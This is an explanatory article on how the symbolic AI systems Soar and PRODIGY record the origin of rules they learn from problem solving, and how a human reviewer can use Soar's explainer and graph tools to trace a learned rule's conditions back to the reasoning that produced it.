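# Tracing machine-learned rules back to the problem solving that produced them

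## Learned rules, problem-solving episodes and records of origin

Some artificial intelligence systems learn from their own problem solving by working through a problem step by step, then storing a rule or an annotated solution so that the next similar problem takes less work. Two long-running examples, Soar and PRODIGY, come from symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit statements a person can read. Soar is a general architecture for building agents, in development since the early 1980s. PRODIGY is a planning system that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built as a testbed for machine learning.

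Both systems can store a record of origin, or provenance, alongside what they learned. This record describes the episode, meaning the single stretch of problem solving, that led to a learned rule or a stored solution. It can help an overseer, the person or team who decides whether to keep a learned rule as it is, narrow its conditions or remove it. How much it helps depends on what kind of record it is and on what the overseer means by "safe".

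### How Soar learns a rule

A rule in Soar is an if-then statement that lists conditions and actions. The rule fires when its conditions match working memory, Soar's store of facts about the current situation. Each element of working memory is a triple of object, attribute and value, such as "block B1, on top of, table T1". Soar's manual gives the example of a rule that proposes moving block A onto block B if both are clear. With variables in place of the names, the same rule covers any two clear blocks. Each match to particular facts counts as a separate firing, so if A and B are both clear, the rule fires once for moving A onto B and once for moving B onto A.

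Soar chooses between operators, which are candidate actions such as moving a block or turning a robot. Some rules propose operators, some compare them, and some carry out the one selected. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, describes a robot that has to reach a distant room and could start by moving into any of several adjacent ones. If it has rules that compare the options, it selects one and moves; otherwise Soar reaches an impasse. Impasses also arise when no rule proposes an operator, or when the agent has selected an operator but has no rules for carrying it out.

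Soar responds to an impasse by opening a substate, a separate workspace for resolving it. Reasoning in the substate has access to everything in the state above, called the superstate. The robot can use the substate to simulate each possible move, check which one brings it closer to the target room, and create a preference for that move. Because the preference is relevant to the decision in the superstate, it becomes part of the superstate. A fact created in a substate that becomes part of the superstate is called a result. Soar can now make the decision, and it discards the rest of the substate.

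A result also triggers learning. In a process called backtracing, Soar follows the facts behind the result back through the rule firings that created them and collects the superstate facts on which the reasoning relied. Those facts, with variables replacing particular objects, become the conditions of a new rule, called a chunk, and the result becomes its action. In a similar situation later, the chunk fires immediately and no substate opens. According to *Procedural Knowledge Learning*, the Soar manual's chapter on learning, a single chunk can replace hundreds of rule firings.

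Users have to switch chunking on. Soar then adds each chunk to its rules as soon as the result appears, without review unless the user has set it to stop after each learning episode. Soar forms no chunk if an impasse disappears without a result resolving it. In the manual's example, an agent is working out whether to move block A or block B onto block C when a child throws block A out of a window.

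### Planning in PRODIGY

In PRODIGY, an operator describes an action by its preconditions, which must hold before the action, and its effects, which hold after it. A problem consists of an initial state and a goal, and a plan is a sequence of operators that leads from one to the other. Veloso, Carbonell and colleagues (1995), in *Integrating Planning and Learning*, illustrate this with a drill press. The goal is a hole in a metal part, which requires a twist drill in the press and a small guiding spot already on the part. Making the spot requires a different bit. PRODIGY works backwards, picking an operator that would achieve the goal, turning any unmet preconditions into subgoals, and repeating the process for those. The finished plan mounts the part and the spot drill, makes the spot, swaps the bits and drills the hole.

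Most problems involve choices, and some choices lead to dead ends. *Derivational Analogy in PRODIGY* (Veloso and Carbonell, 1993) gives the example of a rocket that can fly from A to B but not back, and two objects at A that must get to B. If a planner finishes delivering one object before considering the other, the second object is stranded at A. PRODIGY's planner also reaches this dead end, but in simulation, so it can backtrack until it finds the plan that loads both objects before the flight.

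The finished plan reads: load, load, fly, unload, unload. It contains no sign of the failed attempt, and so no explanation of why both loadings come first. Carbonell (1985), in *Derivational Analogy*, had proposed reusing whole lines of reasoning, decisions and justifications included, and PRODIGY does this by storing the plan as a derivation: the solution together with the decisions that produced it and the reasons for them. A justification, in PRODIGY, is the reason stored with a decision. (Soar's manual uses the same word for something unrelated, a temporary rule that Soar builds when learning is off.)

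PRODIGY can also learn if-then rules that steer its search. In one example from Veloso and colleagues, two parts both need holes, and if one is already in the press, the planner works on it first. This rule only changes the order in which the planner tries things. Other rules remove options altogether, and Veloso and colleagues warn that a badly made one can cut off the branch that holds the solution. A learned rule can therefore do harm by preventing something as well as by causing it.

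### Learning from one example by explaining it

Chunking and PRODIGY's derivations both belong, loosely, to a family of methods called explanation-based learning. An explanation-based learner takes a single example, uses knowledge it already has to explain why the example works, and keeps only the features that the explanation needed. Many other learning methods instead compare many examples and look for what they share. Ellman (1987), in *Explanation-Based Learning*, illustrates the idea with the card game hearts, where a student watches a teacher play the seven of hearts on a trick led with the eight. The student reasons that hearts carry penalty points, so it is best to lose this trick, and that high cards are a liability later, so it is best to get rid of the highest card that is sure to lose. The explanation doesn't use the players' scores, the number of the trick or the teacher's spades,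 so the student can drop those facts and form a general rule that when a trick contains hearts, a player should play the highest legal card guaranteed to lose it.

A rule learned from an explanation is only as reliable as the knowledge behind that explanation. Ellman notes that players try to keep their points low in the simplest version of hearts, and that other versions are more complicated. A student who is mistaken about which version is being played will still produce a coherent explanation and rule.

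Researchers disagreed about the boundaries of this family of methods. Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli (1986), in *Explanation-Based Generalization*, offered a unifying account, and DeJong and Mooney (1986), in *Explanation-Based Learning*, replied that it missed certain aspects of the systems they were developing. Soar's designers developed chunking independently, and Rosenbloom and Laird (1986), in *Mapping Explanation-Based Generalization onto Soar*, described it as similar to explanation-based generalization but not the same. For an overseer, the important point is that all these methods base the learned item on an explanation, and the explanation on what the system already took to be true.

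### Readable rules that still puzzle

Chunks have the same form as hand-written rules, so anyone who knows the notation can read them, but understanding them is harder. Soar's manual includes a chunk from an agent that does column subtraction. It has more than thirty conditions and one action, which writes the answer digit for the current column. Some conditions are predictable, such as that the problem is a subtraction, that the top digit is smaller than the bottom digit, and that the top digit plus ten, minus the bottom digit, gives the answer. Others look out of place, such as that the top digit of the next column is less than one and the top digit of the column after that is at least one. The rule also looks up the number one twice, under two different variable names.

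Each of these conditions makes sense as a statement about digits, but the rule does not show why the answer in one column should depend on a digit two places away. The explanation is in the episode. It is easier to see in an older version of Soar, whose chunks kept the actual digits: 0 minus 7 in the current column, a 0 beside it that has become a 9, a 5 beyond that which has become a 4, and the answer 3. This is borrowing across a zero, as in 500 minus 7. The number one appears twice because the agent subtracted one in two columns.

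The newer version needs 8 rules of that kind, down from 1,263 in the older one. This is a large gain for the agent, but probably not for a person trying to guess how any one rule arose, because variables have replaced the specific digits that gave clues to its origin. According to the manual, the newer analysis makes it far more difficult to understand how learned rules came about.

Most readers can reconstruct this story because they learned subtraction at school. If the task were unfamiliar, an overseer could easily mistake a distant condition in a rule for an accident and delete it. Without its conditions on the other two columns, the subtraction rule would write a 3 for 0 minus 7 even when there was nothing to the left to borrow from.

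Soar's manual calls a learned rule, or chunk, correct if it always gives the result that the original reasoning would have given. If the chunk were prevented from firing, the agent should open a substate, go through the same reasoning as when it learned the chunk, and produce the same result. A rule is overgeneral if it can fire in situations where the original reasoning would never have occurred. Chunking aims for the most general rule that is still correct.

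Every overgeneral rule is incorrect, but some incorrect rules are not overgeneral. Suppose the reasoning in the substate involved a random choice. A rule that always repeats the outcome may fire in just the right situations and still be incorrect, because the same reasoning could have gone the other way. (Soar checks for random choices and stores no chunk when it finds one.)

A rule is "correct" here if it accurately summarizes the reasoning that produced it, even if that reasoning was wrong about the world.

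### Three kinds of record

The simplest record of origin is a pointer to the source episode. The names Soar gives its chunks come close to being such pointers. One chunk in the manual has a name ending in "OpNoChange*t6-1", and the record of its formation dates the learning to time 6, so the name seems to encode both the type of impasse and the time. A pointer takes almost no space to store, but it is useful only if a record of that episode survives. Soar has an episodic memory, which stores a snapshot after every decision (Soar's own literature calls each snapshot an "episode"), and Laird lists reconstructing and debugging past behaviour among its uses. However, the snapshots cover the top-level state, whereas chunks come from reasoning in substates, so the snapshots omit much of what a reviewer would want to see.

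A dependency trace records the rule firings that contributed to a result and the links between them. The chunk with the long name sends a command to move a gripper above a block, and its trace contains five rule firings. One of the chunk's conditions is that the gripper is holding nothing. The trace links this condition to the rule that proposed the move, so a reader can see how the condition got into the chunk. The subtraction rule lacked this sort of information.

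A record of the reasons for choices can include information that a dependency trace misses. The rocket plan depends on two loadings, a flight and two unloadings. The abandoned attempt to fly early contributed nothing to the final plan, so a dependency trace would leave it out, but PRODIGY's derivation keeps it. The entry for the decision to turn to the second object shows that the planner had first tried moving the rocket, and that this failed because no operator could bring the rocket back to A. Recorded reasons are sometimes uninformative, since PRODIGY may have picked an option arbitrarily, and the record then shows only that.

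### What "safe to keep" means

An overseer who asks whether a rule is safe to keep is really asking three things:

1. Does the rule reproduce the original reasoning wherever it fires?
2. Were the premises of that reasoning true, and are they still?
3. Are the rule's effects acceptable?

The robot that simulated its moves might learn a rule to prefer the east door whenever it is heading for the kitchen. If the simulation relied on the robot's arms being empty but the rule omits that condition, the rule will fire even when the robot is carrying a wide tray and the original reasoning would have chosen another door. This is a failure on the first question, and it is what Soar's manual means by an incorrect rule. Alternatively, the rule may match the reasoning, but the robot's map was wrong from the start or has become wrong since someone locked the east door. Or the rule may match the reasoning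 and the map may be accurate, but the route runs through a room where people are sleeping. In that last case the reasoning contained no error, but it didn't take the sleepers into account.

The first two questions are harder to separate when the agent's own knowledge changes. If the robot updates its map after someone locks the door, fresh reasoning would pick a different route, so the old rule now fails Soar's test for correctness too. The manual lists later changes in stored knowledge among the sources of incorrect rules. But if the map stays out of date, the old rule and fresh reasoning will still produce the same route, and comparing them won't reveal that both are wrong about the door.

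A failure on the first question also does not settle the third. An overgeneral rule may act acceptably in the extra situations it covers, so an overseer could reasonably keep it even though it is incorrect by the manual's definition.

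## How Soar traces a learned rule's dependencies and generalises from them

To build a chunk that reproduces the original reasoning, Soar has to determine which facts the reasoning relied on and how far those facts could have varied without changing the outcome. It finds the facts by recording rule firings and tracing back through them. It gets the permitted variation from the variables and tests in the rules that fired.

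### A closed door and a badge

A robot stands in front of a closed door, and none of its rules proposes anything to do. Soar reaches an impasse and opens a substate. The superstate holds five facts: door D1 is closed, D1 has the code 7, the robot holds badge K1, K1 has the code 7, and the battery is at 80 percent. Three of the robot's rules match only in substates:

- Rule A: if a door is closed and the robot holds a badge with the same code as the door, mark the door as openable.
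- Rule B: if a door is openable, propose opening it.
- Rule C: copy the battery level into the substate.

Rules A and C write their facts in the substate. Rule B puts its proposal in the superstate, where the robot was stuck.

Each time a rule fires, Soar creates an instantiation, which is a record of that firing. The record lists the facts that matched the rule's conditions and the facts that the rule created, and it keeps the variables and tests of the original rule alongside them. If the firing tested a fact that an earlier firing created, Soar links the two records. In the example, it records three firings:

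| Firing | Facts tested | Where those facts came from | Fact created |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | D1 is closed; D1 has code 7; the robot holds K1; K1 has code 7 | Superstate | D1 is openable (substate) |
| Rule C | The battery is at 80 percent | Superstate | Copy of the battery level (substate) |
| Rule B | D1 is openable | Rule A's firing | Proposal to open D1 (superstate) |

Soar makes these records while the agent is still working on the problem, before it is clear which firings will matter. According to its manual, Soar also makes records for facts that no rule created. For example, when an agent cannot choose between several operators, Soar itself lists the candidates in the substate and records that each entry depends on an operator in the superstate. It makes similar records for facts retrieved from long-term memory.

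After every firing in a substate, Soar checks whether any of the new facts has become part of the superstate. The proposal to open D1 has, so it is a result and learning begins, while the "openable" mark and the copied battery level remain only in the substate. A result can bring other facts into the superstate with it. Here these are the proposal's attributes, such as the name of the action and the door it applies to, and Soar includes them in the chunk's actions.

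### From the result back to the conditions

Backtracing starts from the rule firing that created the result. Soar checks whether each fact that the firing tested belongs to the superstate. If it does, the fact becomes a condition of the chunk. If it exists only in the substate, Soar moves to the firing that created it and repeats the check.

In the example, this takes three steps:

1. Soar starts with Rule B's firing, which tested a single fact, that D1 is openable. This fact exists only in the substate.
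2. Soar follows the link to Rule A's firing, which created that fact.
3. Rule A's firing tested four facts, all of them in the superstate. Soar keeps all four as conditions and has nothing left to trace.

The first draft of the chunk contains the facts as they stood: if D1 is closed, D1 has code 7, the robot holds K1 and K1 has code 7, propose opening D1. Soar then replaces particular objects and values with variables wherever its analysis permits. The finished chunk is:

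> If a door is closed, the robot holds a badge, and the door and the badge have the same code, propose opening that door.

Soar treats the new chunk as having already fired on the facts that produced it, because otherwise the chunk would immediately propose opening D1 again.

The dependency trace consists of the firings of Rules A and B and the link between them. Backtracing never reached Rule C's firing, so the chunk has no condition about the battery. The chunk also has no condition about the door being openable, because that was only an intermediate step. The chunk shows that the badge has to match, but only the trace shows that the match mattered because it made the door openable.

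Before adding a chunk to the agent's rules, Soar sorts its conditions to make matching more efficient, so the order of the conditions doesn't show how the reasoning proceeded either.

By default, backtracing does not follow the rules that compare operators. In *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules*, Kim and Rosenbloom illustrate this kind of omission with a variant of Soar's learning, applied to the problem of whether a route exists from point A to point C on a small grid. One rule proposes a move to each neighbouring point, another prefers moves to the right, a third carries out the chosen move and a fourth detects arrival at the goal. The system moves from A to B and then to C. Because the analysis leaves out the preference for moves to the right, the learned rule covers any goal two moves away, in any direction.

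The usual argument for leaving such preferences out is that they affect only how quickly a system finds a solution. In some agents they also affect whether the solution is right, and Soar can be set to trace them too. Leaving them out can also make the learned rule slow to match. The original reasoning followed one route across the grid, but matching the rule can mean searching every two-move route.

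A chunk also loses the trace's branching structure. A trace branches because several rule firings can feed into one, whereas a chunk is a flat list of conditions. Kim and Rosenbloom (1996), in *Learning Efficient Rules by Maintaining the Explanation Structure*, tested an experimental version of Soar whose learned rules kept the branches. On a task of filling a magic square one tile at a time, each step took an average of 4.51 seconds without learning and 0.50 seconds with the branching rules. With flat rules, the system ran out of memory while learning from the first step. However, Kim and Rosenbloom warn that branching rules may be harder to read. For a reviewer, a flat rule with a separate trace is probably better.

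### How much the reasoning looked at

Early versions of Soar used a cruder method to decide which facts mattered. *Chunking in Soar* (Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell, 1985) describes a version that listed every fact from outside the substate that any rule had matched during the problem solving. All of these were candidates for the chunk's conditions, whether or not they had contributed to the result. In the door example, the list would have included the battery level. That version also left constants such as numbers unchanged, so the robot's chunk would have fired only when the battery was at exactly 80 percent.

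Laird and colleagues recognised that when an agent explored an unsuccessful path, its rules could test facts irrelevant to the eventual solution, and those facts could still end up in the chunk. They mention an experimental version that avoided this by analysing the dependencies between rule firings, but they did not use it for the results in their paper.

Even the cruder method produced somewhat general rules, because most facts were never added to the list. Laird and colleagues demonstrated this on the Eight Puzzle, in which a player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three frame. While judging one move, the agent never examined which tile was moving or where in the frame the move took place. The resulting chunk included neither detail, so it could apply to other tiles and positions.

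This kind of generality depends on how the designer stores the facts. Another Eight Puzzle program, by the computer scientist Richard Korf, stored the board as a compact list of positions, with tile 1's position first, tile 2's second, and so on. A rule cannot look up a position in this list without specifying the tile, so chunks learned from it would test the tile's identity even when the reasoning depended only on its position. Laird and colleagues stored tiles, cells and the connections between them separately, so rules could test one without the others.

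An oddly narrow condition in a chunk may matter to the task, or it may be there only because the agent had no way to look up one fact without another. The trace can show which rule tested the fact, but a reviewer would need to understand how the designer represented the task to tell which explanation is right.

### Literal values and variables

Backtracing finds the facts that mattered, but it does not show which parts of those facts could have been different. In the door example, where the code was 7, Soar has to decide whether the chunk should require a code of 7 or accept any code that matches on the door and the badge.

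Before version 9.6, Soar's trace contained only the facts that had matched, with their actual values. Soar replaced object labels, such as D1 and K1, with variables, because these labels are temporary and a rule that mentioned them would never apply again. It left everything else unchanged, so the robot would have learned a separate chunk for each door code it came across, such as 7 or 12.

Soar also needed a heuristic for deciding which objects had to be the same. In the 1985 version, if one object appeared in two places, the chunk required the same object in both, and if two different objects appeared, it required them to differ. Suppose Rule A had also checked that the door has an owner and that the badge has an issuer, without comparing them. If the owner and issuer happened to be the same company, the chunk would have applied only to badges issued by the door's owner, and if they happened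 to be different companies, only to badges issued by another company. Laird and colleagues chose this approach to avoid overly general chunks, at the risk of overly specific ones.

The current version of chunking, explanation-based behavior summarization, also keeps the variables and tests of the original rules in the trace, which the manual calls a behavior trace. Laird credits this version to a 2022 dissertation by Assanie. Rule A uses the same variable for the door's code and the badge's code, so Soar can determine that the reasoning depended on the two codes matching and not on the number itself. The owner and the issuer would have separate variables, so the chunk would accept any combination of companies.

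The record still contains the literal values, so a reviewer can trace "a door and a badge with the same code" back to the particular door, badge and code the robot learned from.

### Identities

Each rule has its own variables, so Soar has to work out which variables in different rules stand for the same thing. Rule A might use *x* for a door while Rule B uses *y* for the same door. Soar can't match variables by name, because designers can use *x* for a door in one rule and for a badge in another.

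Soar solves this with identities. The manual defines an identity as the set of variables, across all the firings in a trace, that stand for a single object. Two variables share an identity if they have the same name within a single firing, or if they occupy corresponding places in a fact that one firing created and another tested. Rule A created the fact that *x* is openable, and Rule B tested it as the fact that *y* is openable, so *x* and *y* share an identity. When Soar forms the chunk, it gives each identity a single variable.

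Soar assigns identities as rules fire, then revises them during backtracing because one variable can inherit two identities. Suppose Rule B required the door to be openable and on the robot's route, and another rule had used a map in the superstate to mark D1 as on the route. Rule B's door variable then inherits one identity from each of the two marks. Since Rule B required a single door to satisfy both conditions, Soar joins the identities, and the chunk uses the same variable throughout. Without this step, the chunk could propose opening a door that is off the route because some other door was on it.

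In other cases, the reasoning leaves no room for variation, and Soar fixes an identity to a literal value. This happens automatically where the original rule contains a constant, such as "closed" in Rule A. It can also happen through the interaction of two rules:

- One rule creates a fact with a constant in it, and another tests that fact with a variable. If a rule always marks supply rooms as "low risk" and a later rule copies the risk level into its proposal, the level in the chunk has to be "low".
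- One rule creates a fact using a variable, and another tests it for a specific value. If a rule copies the door's code into the substate and a later rule goes ahead only if the copy is 7, the chunk applies only to doors with code 7.

Calculations can also make a chunk more specific. In the manual's example, one rule adds two numbers and another returns the total only if it is less than 5. Conditions in Soar rules cannot contain calculations, so no single rule can test whether two numbers add up to less than 5. Soar therefore fixes both numbers at the values they had when it learned the chunk, which makes the chunk correct but limits it to those two numbers.

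Parts of this approach appeared earlier in experimental work by Kim and Rosenbloom. Their system replaced each recorded firing with the original rule, gave every variable a unique name, and matched the variables wherever one rule's action had satisfied another's condition. They noted that Soar's ordinary chunking at the time generalised from the recorded firings alone and could produce overspecialised rules.

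Identities also explain why chunks sometimes contain conditions that look like duplicates. If two conditions in the trace match the same superstate fact, the current version of Soar normally keeps both and gives them separate variables, because they may have tested the fact for different reasons and two different facts might satisfy them in future. A designer who is certain that the same fact will always satisfy both, for example because the robot has only one gripper, can use a setting to make Soar merge the conditions.

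### Constraints and repaired conditions

Rules often limit the values a variable can take. Suppose Rule A also copied the door's weight into the substate, and Rule B proposed opening a door only if its weight was under 20 kilograms. Rule B's test applies to a substate fact, and substate facts do not become conditions of the learned rule. If Soar dropped the test, the robot would learn to propose opening doors of any weight.

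To prevent this, Soar stores each limit with the identity it applies to, rather than with the variable or the fact. The copied weight shares an identity with the weight in the superstate. Soar collects the 20-kilogram limit during backtracing and, when it forms the chunk, attaches that limit to the condition on the door's actual weight. It does the same for comparisons between two identities, such as a requirement that the robot's current room and destination differ.

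Soar sometimes has to reverse a comparison. If the reasoning required one value to be greater than another, and Soar has fixed the first value at 3, it can instead test that the second value is less than 3. The chunk may then contain a test that appears in none of the original rules, even though it follows from them. Soar also simplifies overlapping limits. If one rule allowed a value to be *a*, *b* or *c* and another allowed *b*, *c* or *d*, the chunk allows only *b* or *c*.

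Soar also adds conditions when it repairs a chunk. Every object in a rule must be reachable from a state through a chain of attributes, such as from the state to a door and from the door to its code. A chunk can lack part of this chain when the reasoning uses something that began in the substate and later became a result.

Suppose the robot builds a plan in a substate and attaches it to the superstate as its "current plan". A later rule in the same substate reads the plan's destination, but finds the plan through the substate's own link to it. The destination now belongs to the superstate, so it should become a condition of the next chunk, but the reasoning provides no route to it from the superstate. Soar therefore searches working memory for the shortest chain of links to the plan and adds a condition for each link. Here, it adds the condition that the plan is the robot's current plan.

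No rule in the trace tested for that condition, which reflects where the plan happened to be when Soar formed the chunk. If a similar plan is later stored as a "backup plan", the chunk won't fire, and the robot must reason through the problem again and learn a second chunk. In the manual's terms, this is mild overspecialisation, which designers can avoid by writing rules that refer to such objects through the superstate. A condition added by repair, unlike the others in a chunk, has no reason in the original problem solving. Soar's explainer reports whether a chunk needed repair, which is worth checking before a reviewer investigates a condition that seems to have no purpose.

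### From 1,263 rules to 8

The subtraction agent's drop from 1,263 rules in Soar 9.4 to 8 in Soar 9.6 gives an idea of how much generality the new analysis adds. The two borrowing rules that the manual prints differ as follows:

| Part of the problem | Rule from Soar 9.4 | Rule from Soar 9.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Current column | 0 minus 7 | Any top digit smaller than the bottom digit |
| Top digit of the next column | 0, now 9 | Any digit less than one, now that digit plus ten, minus one |
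| Top digit of the column after that | 5, now 4 | Any digit of at least one, now one smaller |
| Answer | 3 | The top digit plus ten, minus the bottom digit |

The top digit of a column can be smaller than the bottom digit in 45 ways, and the column that supplies the borrowed ten can have any of nine digits. The newer rule therefore covers 405 combinations of digits, each of which would have needed its own rule in the older version.

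The mechanisms above explain the differences between the printed rules. The older rule has fixed digits, so it needs no "less than" or "at least" tests. The newer rule needs these tests to exclude columns that do not require borrowing. One of them, which checks that the top digit plus ten is at least as large as the bottom digit, is always true. Soar probably carried it over, along with the others, from a rule that checked whether the subtraction was possible.

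The newer rule also has an extra condition, which is a second lookup in the table of arithmetic facts that the agent holds in working memory. In the older rule, both columns that needed an extra ten had a 0 at the top, so a single lookup of the fact that 0 plus ten is 10 served for both. The newer rule has two lookups with different variables because the agent had added ten in the two columns for separate reasons. It can therefore also handle 3 minus 7 next to a zero, where the two columns need different entries from the table.

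The lookup table also helps keep the learned rules general. If the agent had calculated these sums with a built-in function partway through its reasoning, Soar would have had to put the specific digits in the rule, as it did with the two numbers that added up to less than 5. Arithmetic with a lookup table is probably a favourable case for the new method, and the reduction may be smaller for other agents.

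For a reviewer, 8 rules are far more manageable than 1,263. A reviewer would probably read only a sample of the larger set and miss any errors in the rest. But each of the 8 rules is more abstract, and a mistake in one of them can affect hundreds of cases. The newer rule is also harder to check than a fact such as 10 minus 7 is 3, because the reviewer has to work out which columns it covers and whether the same procedure is right for all of them.

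Abstraction can also hide a faulty premise. Suppose the table wrongly gave 10 minus 7 as 4. A rule from Soar 9.4 would include that entry among its conditions, where a careful reader could spot it. A rule from Soar 9.6 would refer only to whatever answer the table gives, so it would look sound. But once someone corrected the table, the newer rule would give the right answer, while the older rule would stop matching and the agent would have to learn a replacement.

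A reviewer of the newer agent should therefore look at both the rule and the literal values in the trace. The values give a concrete case to check, and the rule's variables show how far Soar has generalised from that case.

### Chunks built on earlier chunks

Chunks can take part in later reasoning like any other rule, and Soar can learn new chunks from that reasoning. Suppose the robot has learned the door chunk and later has to choose between two corridors. It simulates each one in a substate. When it simulates the east corridor, the door chunk fires and proposes opening the door at the end, which gives the robot a way through. Soar then learns a second chunk that makes the robot prefer the east corridor when the door at the end is closed and the robot holds a badge whose code matches the door's.

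The trace behind the second chunk includes the door chunk as a single firing. Rules A and B do not appear because they never fired during this episode. A reviewer who wants to know why the badge affects the choice of corridor can follow the trace as far as the door chunk, but must then open the record of how Soar learned that chunk. With more layers of chunks, tracing a rule back to the designer's original rules can require reading several records.

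Layers can also form within a single episode. When one substate opens another, a result from the lower substate may pass through the upper one to a higher state. Soar first learns a chunk from the lower substate. It records that chunk as having fired in the state above, traces back through this firing, and learns a second chunk for the next level. It repeats the process until a chunk creates facts only in the state where it matched. When a setting restricts learning to the lowest substates, layers build up over time instead. As chunks replace the lowest substates, the ones above become the lowest and Soar starts learning from them.

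A single skill can also spread across several chunks that do not build on one another. In the Eight Puzzle, moving a tile into place takes a sequence of moves. Laird and colleagues found that Soar learned a separate chunk for each point in the sequence where the agent had to choose, rather than storing the sequence as a unit. Together, the chunks produced the right moves. A reviewer who examined a single chunk would see only a preference for sliding a tile in a certain direction.

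All of this depends on the earlier records, which Soar's explainer keeps in detail only when the user asks for them. If the user turned on recording after the robot had learned the door chunk, the trace behind the corridor chunk would lead to a rule with no recorded history. The reviewer could still read the door chunk's conditions, but would have to guess at the reasoning that linked them.

A similar gap can arise when an agent learns in some states and not in others. Where learning is off, Soar builds temporary rules and removes them once their conditions no longer match, so a permanent chunk can depend on a temporary rule that no longer exists. The manual recommends that users who turn learning on in only some states consider recording temporary rules as well, so that they can still inspect the reasoning behind those rules.

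## What Soar's explainer shows a reviewer

Soar discards a substate once it has a result, and the details of the reasoning would normally be lost too. The explainer keeps those details so that a person can look up how a chunk was formed. Soar's manual presents it as a partial remedy for a problem the developers created: the analysis that makes newer chunks so general also makes their formation much harder to understand.

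The tool's reference page, Soar's *explain*, contains a sample session about the gripper chunk, which has fourteen conditions and two actions. Five rule firings contributed to it. The agent seems to be the one in Soar's *Blocks-World (Hierarchical)*, a demonstration project with three levels of operators. At the top level, the agent moves a block to a destination. It has no rules for doing this directly, so Soar opens a substate in which the agent picks the block up and puts it down. Picking up the block opens another substate, where the agent opens, closes, raises, lowers or shifts the gripper. The chunk comes from this lowest level. Once the agent has learned the chunk, it can send the gripper towards a block without first opening that substate.

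### The chunk in plain English

A reviewer begins by listing the recorded chunks and picking one by number. This one is named "chunk\*apply\*move-gripper-above\*pass\*top-state\*OpNoChange\*t6-1". Soar's *chunk*, the reference page for the learning settings, explains that such names give the rule that produced the result, the type of impasse, the decision cycle and the chunk's number within that cycle. This was the first chunk of cycle 6, and it arose because the agent had selected an operator but had no rules for carrying it out. Names also mark chunks that Soar built on other chunks, so a reviewer knows when there is at least one more record to open.

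The first screen prints the chunk with numbered conditions. In plain English, the rule is:

> If the agent is picking up a block, the block is clear, and the gripper is raised, empty and not already above that block, tell the gripper to move above it.

Next to each condition, the screen shows the shortest path from the rule firing that tested the fact to the one that created the result. Firing 30 proposed moving the gripper, and firing 31 sent the command.

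| Conditions | What they require | Origin printed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The current state has a link to the top state | None |
| 2–3 | The agent is not evaluating a possible operator | None |
| 4–7 | There is a gripper, and it is raised, empty and above something | Firing 30, then 31 |
| 8–10 | There is a place to write commands for the gripper | Firing 31 |
| 11 | A block is clear, and it is not the thing under the gripper | Firing 30, then 31 |
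| 12–14 | The agent has selected the operator of picking up that block | None |

The origin is blank for six of the fourteen conditions, including the three that tie the command to the agent's current task. Without those three, the agent would send the gripper towards any clear block, whether or not it was trying to pick one up.

A reviewer can infer some of the origins left blank. Firings 27, 28 and 29 are on the list of contributors but never appear in the origin column. Judging by their names, they copied three things into the substate: the link to the top state, the name of the operator the agent was carrying out, and the block it wanted. Condition 1 therefore probably came from firing 27, and conditions 12 to 14 from firings 28 and 29. The sample session doesn't open any of these firings, but a reviewer could open each with one command.

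Conditions 2 and 3 are harder to explain. They make an exception for "evaluate-operator", which Soar agents use to try out options in simulation. Soar's *Blocks-World (Hierarchical Look-Ahead)* describes a version of the agent that looks ahead in this way, so the exception may come from general-purpose rules that the two versions share. It seems to have no effect in this chunk, because a state has only one selected operator at a time and conditions 12 to 14 already require that operator to be picking up a block. The screen doesn't mark the exception as redundant, so a reviewer has to know how Soar selects operators to recognize that it is.

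The printout also has two small faults. The second action gives the gripper's destination as *c1*, a variable that appears in none of the conditions, but the number beside it, 161, identifies it as the block. Condition 11 has the right variables but the wrong numbers. It lists 161 twice, which would require the block to differ from itself. In both places, a careful reader can use one column to correct the other.

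### Tracing one condition

Suppose a reviewer wants to know why condition 6 requires the gripper to be empty. The formation screen starts at the end of the reasoning, with firing 31, which created the result. The rule that fired has seven conditions. For each one, the screen shows whether it tested a superstate fact and, if not, which firing created the fact. Three conditions concern the operator that moves the gripper, and their facts came from firing 30. A fourth fact, the link to the top state, came from firing 27. The other three facts were already in the top state and concern the place where the agent writes its commands. None of the seven conditions tests what the gripper is holding.

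The next step is to open firing 30. Its rule, which proposes moving the gripper, has nine conditions. The facts for the first four came from firings 27, 28 and 29. The other five tested the top state directly, and condition 6 is in the chunk because one of them requires the gripper to be empty.

The trace ends there because a person wrote that rule. The designer presumably reasoned that a full gripper can't pick up a second block, but the explainer has no record of designers' reasoning.

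By default, the explainer shows each firing with the variables from the original rule, but a reviewer can switch to a view that shows the actual facts. In this episode, the block was B3, and the empty gripper was above T1, presumably the table. The chunk also covers a gripper that starts above another block, which did not happen in this episode. A reviewer can quickly find such untried cases by comparing the two views.

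In the general view, each variable has an identity number. The same block is number 154 in firing 30 and 161 in firing 31, because Soar gave it two identities and later joined them. A separate identity screen lists these joins. It also lists the identities that Soar fixed at a literal value where the original rule had a variable, which would help a reviewer see why a chunk accepts only doors with code 7. However, this screen works only in a debug build, because collecting the data slows Soar down. The sample on Soar's page covers firings 36 to 65, so it must come from a different run and doesn't help with the gripper chunk.

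Another screen was meant to show where the limits on a chunk's variables came from, but the developers have not implemented it. The gripper chunk's only such limit is that the block must not be the thing already under the gripper, which is easy to find in firing 30. The subtraction chunk has several "less than" and "at least" tests, and a reviewer would have to open its firings one by one to find the rules behind them.

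The statistics screen shows whether Soar detected any potential problems while building the chunk. For the gripper chunk, it shows that the reasoning did not depend on the absence of a fact in the substate, and that neither the conditions nor the actions needed repair. It also shows that Soar merged two conditions. This fits the guess about the blank origins, since firings 28 and 29 would both have tested the selected operator. A clean screen means only that Soar found none of the problems it checks for, and it does not check for every known problem.

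### The graph view

The gripper chunk has only five firings, so a reviewer can read them one at a time. For larger chunks, Soar can draw the whole trace. Soar's *visualize* describes a graph that contains the chunk and every contributing firing, with arrows from the rules that created facts to the rules that tested them. The graph also marks the conditions that tested superstate facts and so ended up in the chunk. A user can have each rule drawn in full or only by name, and showing only names makes a large graph easier to survey before looking at the details. A second kind of graph shows how Soar joined identities, which can explain why two parts of a chunk share a variable.

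The manual calls these graphs the easiest way to understand quickly how a rule was formed. They would also solve the problem of the blank origins, provided they include the links that the text screen leaves out.

The visualizer needs Graphviz, a free drawing program, and the developers have tested it only on Mac and Linux. It saves each graph as a file, which a reviewer can attach to a written decision about the rule. It normally numbers the files, but it overwrites any existing file of the same name. A reviewer can keep graphs from several runs by giving each run its own file name.

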